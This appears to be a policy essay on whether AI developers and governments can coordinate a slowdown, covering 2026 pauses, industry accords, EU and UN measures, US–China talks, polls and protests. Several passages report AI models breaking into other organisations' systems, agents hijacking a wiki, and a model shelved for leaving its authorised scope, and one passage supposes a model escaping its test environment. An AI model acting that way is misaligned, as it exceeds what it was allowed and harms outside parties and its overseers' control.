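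Their commitments were narrower than this support suggests. Amodei committed Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. In November, Amodei wrote that evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk and Hassabis made no specific commitment in their posts. None of the four named a date for slowing down, a maximum speed or a finding that would make all of them stop.

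Meta did not join the endorsements. Three days later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He held that a company can decide for itself when to hold back, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done until then. But a company that relies only on its own judgement can misjudge a danger that its rivals have noticed.

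The companies that had endorsed pacing continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though it restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). By late October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, the second-smallest of its four model sizes (Willison, 2026). It had shelved the October release of the largest version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

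Nobody had promised to hold back a model, and the companies had probably done most of the training for these releases before 12 September. But the Anthropic and Google announcements both came during OpenAI's 11-day pause. OpenAI had disclosed the pause by 25 September, so Google could have known about it when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Under a coordinated halt, Google might at least have had to check its own model first for the problem OpenAI had found.

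The timing of the endorsements is also somewhat suspicious. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra nine days earlier, after what it called its largest training run. A company that has just released its best model loses less from a slowdown than one about to release its own. The Soviet Union had a similar advantage when it halted nuclear tests in 1958. Berkowitz also notes that the congressional elections were 51 days away and that lawmakers were calling for action. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their support for pacing was otherwise "just another bid for regulatory capture".

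Amodei announced Anthropic's delay 11 weeks later. It partly met Sacks's demand for a unilateral step, but it was short and Anthropic chose the terms.

### Why companies paused alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused without knowing that anyone would join them, even though a developer that halts alone gets its worst outcome in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. The most likely explanation is that these pauses had different payoffs from a general halt. A company whose models break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, regulation and damage to its own systems, so it has good reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do. Pausing part of its work for two weeks also sets a company back much less than halting everything for six months.

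OpenAI nevertheless said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If so, better information about rivals might persuade it to pause for longer. But a company that wanted its rivals to slow down would say the same thing, and outsiders cannot measure how much the pause hurt OpenAI.

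Amodei gives another reason for acting alone, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media can have a similar effect. This would let a safety practice spread without a contract, a vote or any risk under competition law.

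OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits this account. But evaluators don't slow a company down much, so OpenAI gave up fairly little by matching that step. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, OpenAI responded the same day by proposing shared limits rather than a delay of its own. Competition for staff and reputation may therefore spread precautions better when they don't slow companies down much.

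Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence others in this way, which encourages them to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the extra speed. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not, and that outside pressure has sometimes forced its decisions.

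Both companies have also made promises that don't depend on what rivals do. In September OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. On 30 November it added that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Amodei wrote the same day that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. These promises go further than the earlier ones, but each company decides for itself whether its own condition has been met. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model would find it hard to judge that impartially.

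The companies had not agreed on a joint trigger by early December. OpenAI's 30 November proposal left undecided the first limit, how to check it and any penalty, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei concluded that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. Without a law or a binding agreement, Anthropic could decide in January that its safeguards are good enough to start training a model, while OpenAI could decide that its own are not good enough for a similar one.

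## Texts that companies and governments signed together

By signing the same text, several companies could agree on a common test of their safeguards and on who would apply it. By early December 2026, AI companies and governments had agreed to several joint texts, but none required its signatories to halt development together. Most signatories promised to test models, publish policies, share information or keep talking.

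### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies accepted them at once and four more later. The twenty included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to specify the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The promise to halt made no exception for a company whose rivals carried on. But each company chose its own thresholds, and a danger found at one company did not oblige the others to act.

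By the spring of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, some of which predated the Seoul summit. Several companies have since loosened theirs. In its revised policy, Anthropic promises to delay dangerous AI only while it has a significant lead, which is hard to reconcile with what it accepted in Seoul. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by publishing safety information about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model late. Google said it stood by its commitments. The commitments named nobody to hear complaints, so the politicians could do little except write an open letter.

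### An agreement to share warnings

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats from people who attack or misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or any Chinese developer.

Such warnings are a necessary part of any coordinated pause. Under Alaga and Schuett's procedure, the other developers stop work on similar models once they learn that a model has failed a test, but a Forum member that receives the same news can keep training. The Forum also announced no penalty for a member that withholds a warning, and members can use their caution about competition law as an excuse for withholding one.

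### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners could comment. No company could veto the text, and each could only accept or reject the finished code or one of its three chapters.

This resembles the take-it-or-leave-it offers that Romer and Rosenthal analysed, in which how much the proposer can demand depends on what happens if the offer is rejected. Here, a company that rejects the code must still obey the AI Act, but has to find its own way to prove that it does.

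The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable under criteria they set beforehand. They must usually have outside evaluators test it and must report serious incidents to the AI Office. A first report is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

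OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers also cover Meta, because its duties come from the Act, not the code.

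The fines may be too small to stop a determined developer. In the earlier example, only a penalty above $4 billion would deter a developer from ignoring a pause. A fine of 3% of turnover exceeds that amount only for companies with turnover above about $133 billion, which are the largest technology groups. Losing European customers might deter a smaller developer more. By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how firmly it will use them.

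### The White House Accord

Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined the following year, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). xAI did not take part. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, which removed much of the policy those commitments were meant to support.

Only six companies signed Trump's safety accord of 29 September 2026: the five leading US AI developers and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed Biden's commitments, are not on the list of signatories in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

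The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

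The Accord leaves each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor and no single way to test models, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

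Suppose C's auditor finds that C's new model can break out of its test environment. Under the Accord, the auditor reports this to C's board committee, which must make sure C deals with it. D may have a similar model, but the Accord doesn't require anyone to tell D, and D wouldn't have to stop if it knew.

The last two layers may also not be independent. Each company hires its own auditor, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on its board. An outside auditor could still make it harder for a company's staff to hide a problem from its directors.

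The first version had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on some, as CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

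These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word to hire an auditor by New Year. It is harder to judge the quality of the audit. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the standards are due, so some auditors may begin work without knowing what they should measure the company against.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord. The FTC can act against companies that mislead their customers, so a firm that falsely claimed to comply would face some legal risk, but one that openly dropped out would face much less. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to make them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

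### Declarations from Paris and New Delhi

Governments found it harder than the companies to agree on a text at the Paris summit of February 2025, which France and India chaired. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement supporting inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it, even though it set no limits on developers.

Britain and the United States had different reasons for not signing. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance in practice and did not do enough on national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A more demanding text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but would probably have made the United States even less willing.

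More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, including China and, this time, the United States and the United Kingdom. The declaration listed voluntary initiatives, many of them about access to AI and its economic benefits. It created no binding duties, so governments could endorse it without changing what they were doing.

### Votes at the United Nations

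In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. The panel has 40 members who review the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks each year. They can't make rules or order anyone to stop developing AI.

The United States asked for a recorded vote six months later, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members, and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected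 to the expert whom Russia had nominated.

The Assembly votes by majority, so the United States couldn't keep the panel empty the way it kept the WTO's Appellate Body empty under a consensus rule. But it lost little by being outvoted, because the panel's findings don't bind it.

At the same meeting, the British representative urged the panel's members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it. The experts face the same choice of voting rule as the developers. If all 40 had to approve every sentence, one sceptic could remove a warning, but if a bare majority were enough, governments could dismiss the report as one side of a dispute.

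The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. It warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva the following week, created no duties for anyone. It ended with calls for an inclusive system of global governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

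Every government had an equal seat in Geneva, which may not favour those who want a halt. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group whose first priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. A majority of states might therefore vote for wider access to AI before voting for a slower pace.

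The consensus of August 2025 had broken down by late November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted on a Russian resolution to support the panel and the dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The text opposed a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies and did not cover military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

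A UN committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions. The EU had welcomed the panel in February, so its objection in November was evidently not to the panel itself, which suggests that who proposes a text can matter as much as its subject.

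The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December. Most Assembly resolutions need a simple majority of the votes for and against, but those on important questions need two-thirds. The Russian text won 58% in committee, so the same share in the full Assembly would be enough unless the resolution counted as an important question. Even if adopted, it would not bind developers, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations.

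*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president at the time of the Geneva meetings, said agreement among its 193 members was "almost impossible". The panel's appointment shows that a large majority can still create an institution, but its votes can't make the countries where frontier developers work accept limits.

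### The United States and China

The US government was more willing to deal with China directly. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to tell the other.

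Defining a reportable incident matters because the parties have an incentive to stay silent. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American company, China might call this an ordinary crime, while the United States might call it an incident that China should have reported. If the two had agreed, for example, to report any unauthorised access by a frontier model within two days, each could at least tell when the other had failed to report it.

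Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the US-China dialogue on superintelligence "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). US and Chinese interests are probably closest on testing standards of this kind.

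Xi and Trump announced no major breakthrough at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account mentioned greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for relations in general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

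The main result, the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, comes from Bessent's interview the day after the talks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". An automatic system that shoots down an incoming missile might violate the first version but comply with the second. Without a text, neither side could prove which version the other had accepted.

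Although Trump opposed global rules in Shenzhen, he later spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He may have meant that he would accept rules agreed with China but not rules from the UN. The leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

China supports talks but has publicly opposed a slowdown. Two days after Amodei published his September essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier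 Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back.

It is hard to tell from this whether China would refuse every slowdown or only the one on offer. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on chip exports to China. A government willing to slow down on equal terms would still have reason to reject that proposal. Gao's remarks sound more like the game theorists' deadlock, but he was speaking as an adviser. Offering to relax some chip controls in return for limits both sides could verify would reveal more about China's preferences than further statements would.

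### How European standards bodies vote

Agreement can also be slow among countries that already have a common law and a voting rule. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to explain how companies can meet its requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards by April 2025. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, took on the work. The way the committee works is a useful guide to how a testing standard for frontier models might fare, although its current standards do not govern the training of such models.

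As at ISO and IEC, experts in a working group draft a standard by consensus, and national standards bodies then vote on it. In the first vote, called the enquiry, the national bodies also comment on the draft. The experts revise it, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote, in which they can approve or reject the text but not change it. Approval takes a majority of the bodies that vote and a larger majority of votes weighted by country size, so neither the small countries nor a few large ones can impose a standard on the rest.

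Companies have no vote at that stage, but their employees do much of the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. A company that fails to stop a requirement in the working group can still try to persuade national bodies to vote against it.

The committee missed its deadline because reaching consensus on so many drafts took longer than the Commission had allowed. The subject was new, the experts were mostly volunteers, and existing international standards dealt with risks to an organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the AI Act covers. The problem extends beyond Europe. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, told Stokel-Walker that consensus had become much more difficult in a more fragmented world.

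In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that they could publish a draft without a formal vote if the national bodies had approved it at the enquiry. They also let small groups of experts finish the six drafts that were furthest behind. This saves time, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject changes that the experts make after the enquiry.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready, and the EU later agreed to a postponement. Companies that opposed those duties therefore benefited from the standards committee's slow pace, even if nobody slowed it down on purpose.

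If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. An agreement on frontier models could go further by making a regulator's draft take effect automatically if the developers haven't agreed on a standard by a certain date. A developer that disliked the draft would then have to negotiate quickly to avoid it.

### Did more signatories mean weaker duties?

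| Text | Who agreed | Who did not | Main duty | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a safety policy and withhold models with intolerable risks | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | 6 companies | xAI, Chinese developers | Share warnings | None announced |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | About two dozen companies at first | Meta, xAI in part, leading Chinese developers | Assess risks, use outside evaluators, report incidents | Fines under the AI Act |
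| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Chinese developers | Controls, audits and a board committee | None |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries | US, UK | None specific | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries | No leading AI power | Voluntary initiatives | None |
| UN panel's appointment, 2026 | 117 countries | US, Paraguay | None for states or companies | None |
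| US–China dialogue, 2026 | 2 countries | Not open to others | Talk, and report undefined incidents | None announced |

The texts backed by the most countries require the least. But a small group doesn't guarantee strong duties, as the dialogue between the United States and China shows. The EU code also has both more signatories and stronger duties than the Accord. This fits Tsebelis's argument that both the number and the preferences of those who must consent matter.

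Legal backing may have affected who signed. All five leading US developers accepted the Seoul commitments and the Accord, neither of which anyone can enforce. Only three signed the whole EU code. Meta refused to sign it, though Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step. However, the code also contained copyright rules, and xAI was willing to sign the safety chapter without them. Companies may also have found it harder to turn down an invitation from their own president than one from the EU. With only five companies and so many differences between the texts, the comparison can't show how much the threat of fines mattered.

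Legal backing has a clearer effect on those who don't sign. Meta refused to sign the EU code, but the AI Act still applied to it, so it had much the same duties and a harder way to show that it met them. If Meta had refused to sign the Accord, the Accord would have placed no duties on it. When one developer could undermine a halt, a law that covers every company in a market is therefore more useful than additional signatures, though it can't reach a developer that stays out of that market.

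The Accord could be a better test of what companies object to. If Congress turned the Accord's four layers into law unchanged, only the enforcement would be new. A company that signed in September and lobbied against such a bill would show that it had accepted the Accord partly because nobody could enforce it.

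## Pressure from outside: surveys, letters, resignations and the threat of law

None of the documents that companies and governments have signed requires developers to halt development together. Voters, employees, campaigners and legislators have pushed for more, while investors, the White House and rivalry with China mostly push the other way.

### How pressure can end a deadlock

Pressure can change what happens if talks fail. In the earlier example of five developers who disagreed about the length of a halt, E wanted 2 months and accepted only halts shorter than 4, because the default was no halt. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that governments will impose a 12-month halt on all five if they don't agree, and that each developer's loss is proportional to the distance from its ideal. E then expects to miss its ideal by 4 months if talks fail, so it accepts a halt of up to 6 months.

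The threat also strengthens the position of A, which wants 12 months and now rejects anything shorter than 3. If the chance of a government halt rises to 75%, the only halts that all five accept are those of 9 to 10 months. If a government halt is certain, A has no reason to settle for less than 12. A threat therefore leaves the most room for bargaining when it is serious but uncertain.

Pressure can also give a developer more reason to keep a public promise. If customers or staff leave when the developer breaks it, that loss works like the deposits discussed earlier. A deadline matters most to a party that gains from delay, such as a developer that keeps training during the talks.

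Finally, outside pressure can draw everyone's attention to the same proposal. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, even if they can't communicate. In an assurance game, a well-known proposal with a date and a limit might make each developer more confident about what the others will do, but it would not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

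### Confined cardinals and deadlocked juries

When Pope Clement IV died in Viterbo in November 1268, about 20 cardinals had to choose his successor by a two-thirds majority, but they were split over French influence in Italy. The town's magistrates locked them in the bishop's palace, cut their food and, according to tradition, removed the roof. A document from June 1270 does describe the palace as roofless. The cardinals elected Gregory X only in September 1271, after handing the choice to a committee of six. Discomfort may have made them willing to change the procedure, but it did not produce a majority by itself.

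In 1274 Gregory made confinement compulsory. After three days the cardinals would get fewer dishes, and after another five only bread, water and wine. They would also lose their church income during the election. The first election under these rules, in 1276, took a day. Later that year one pope suspended the rules and the next revoked them, and long vacancies returned, including one of 27 months. Celestine V restored the rules in 1294, and the next election again took about a day. This is fairly good evidence that the rules worked, although a vacancy that began in 1314 lasted more than two years despite them.

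Celestine's own election illustrates the danger of a hurried choice. He was an elderly hermit who had warned the cardinals that God would punish them for delaying. They elected him, and he resigned after five months.

American judges put a milder kind of pressure on deadlocked juries. In *Allen v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court approved an instruction that asks jurors in the minority to consider whether their doubts are reasonable when so many others disagree. Smith and Kassin (1993) found in an experiment with mock juries that such an instruction made jurors in the minority feel more pressure and change their votes. In 1965 the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the judge had told the jurors that they had to reach a decision. California's highest court rejected the *Allen* instruction in 1977.

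Outside pressure is better suited to getting developers to adopt a testing rule than to getting them to agree on a test result. A developer that gave in to an approaching deadline and agreed that a model was safe would add no evidence of its safety, just as a juror who gives in adds no evidence about the case. Pressure can also weaken a rule, because parties in a hurry may settle on vague wording or a threshold so high that no model reaches it.

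### What the public says

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to polls by Blue Rose Research (2026) and polls reported in Labow (2026) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll with a similar result, and Common Dreams reports a poll on a specific bill. In polls described by Balara (2025) and in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters had to choose between policies.

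| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Blue Rose | 6,594 people on online panels, March 2026 | How do you feel about the current pace? | 57% too fast, 26% right, 2% too slow, 15% not sure |
| Ipsos | Americans, March 2026 | Does AI development need to slow down? | 66% agree |
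| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A temporary ban, or no rules? | 63% ban, 17% no rules |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI until there are safeguards, and ban superintelligence? | 68% support |
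| Fox News | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

Between March and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The two polls give no sign that these incidents changed people's minds about the pace. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 67% in March and 65% in September. Among all respondents it rose from 57% to 64%, but that may come from the wording, because 15% of Blue Rose's respondents said they were not sure.

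Voters prefer safety standards to a ban by about three to one, but they prefer a temporary ban to no rules. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most want safe deployment rather than either extreme. The Data for Progress question combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so the results can't show how many people want only one of them. Both groups also advocate particular policies, so their questions deserve close reading.

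The Fox News question is one-sided in a different way, because few people will say they oppose being careful. Still, competition with China seems to matter less to the public than to officials in Washington. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

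People also want a slower pace for different reasons. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of job losses, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A halt to frontier training might do little for someone who fears that existing models will take their job.

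It is also unclear how much these opinions worry politicians. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. If voters don't think the other party would do better, politicians risk less by ignoring them on AI.

### What experts said in 2023

In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies that want to build artificial general intelligence should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with all 50 practices in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, including pausing development after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. About 98% supported tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the survey did not ask whether a company should pause if its rivals carried on.

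Experts disagreed much more about speed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 35% said a slower pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose a faster one. In both surveys, testing had wider support than slowing down. Both came before the incidents of 2026, so they don't show what experts think now.

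### The open letter and the hunger strikes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

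No frontier developer stopped because of the letter. The threat of a government moratorium was not credible, since no government was preparing one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he presented this as part of OpenAI's own plans. Musk signed the letter and founded a new AI company the same year. Governments became more active. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July, and Britain held a summit on AI safety in November. The letter may have helped, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

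In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other major developers did the same. In San Francisco, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and asked the company to leave the AI race. All three ended their protests without obtaining a pledge.

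A conditional pledge is a clever demand because it commits a company to nothing unless its rivals also agree. Refusing it suggests that the company would prefer to race even if everyone else stopped. Hassabis expressed conditional support for a pause in Davos four months later, and Anthropic did so in June 2026. Both statements resemble what the strikers wanted. But Hassabis was prompted by an interviewer, and Anthropic's statement came with its own research on AI systems that help to build their successors. The strikes may have made the idea of a conditional pause familiar without influencing either statement.

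### Employees who signed and one who left

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

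This modest demand drew support from people who disagree about what should happen next. One signatory at Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter played down the danger. A blunter letter would probably have attracted fewer signatures, much as more demanding treaties have fewer members.

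About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the open letter by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. SpaceXAI was absent. By 6 October the total had reached 1,386 signatures, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but it is better evidence of what the companies were already willing to support than of employees persuading their employers. Amodei had signed it himself, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported. The letter also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack could explain both the number of signatures and the endorsements. The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September might eventually produce the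 tools the letter asked for, though both governments had other reasons to talk.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. He also suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he thought current models posed no such threat.

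Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to make Anthropic look powerful and valuable. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors; he worried that it would as the pressure increased.

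Four days after Coxon resigned, the heads of the four largest US laboratories endorsed a slower pace. His resignation probably influenced the timing of the endorsements more than their content, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks and Congress was calling for action before an election. The weekend before he resigned, Reuters had also revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). The resignation's effect on politics is easier to trace. The next day Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, named Coxon when he came out in favour of a pause, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026).

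### Team Human

More than 60 online video creators launched the Team Human campaign on 3 October, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported. Its statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign also wants governments to track AI chips and set up an international watchdog, according to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*.

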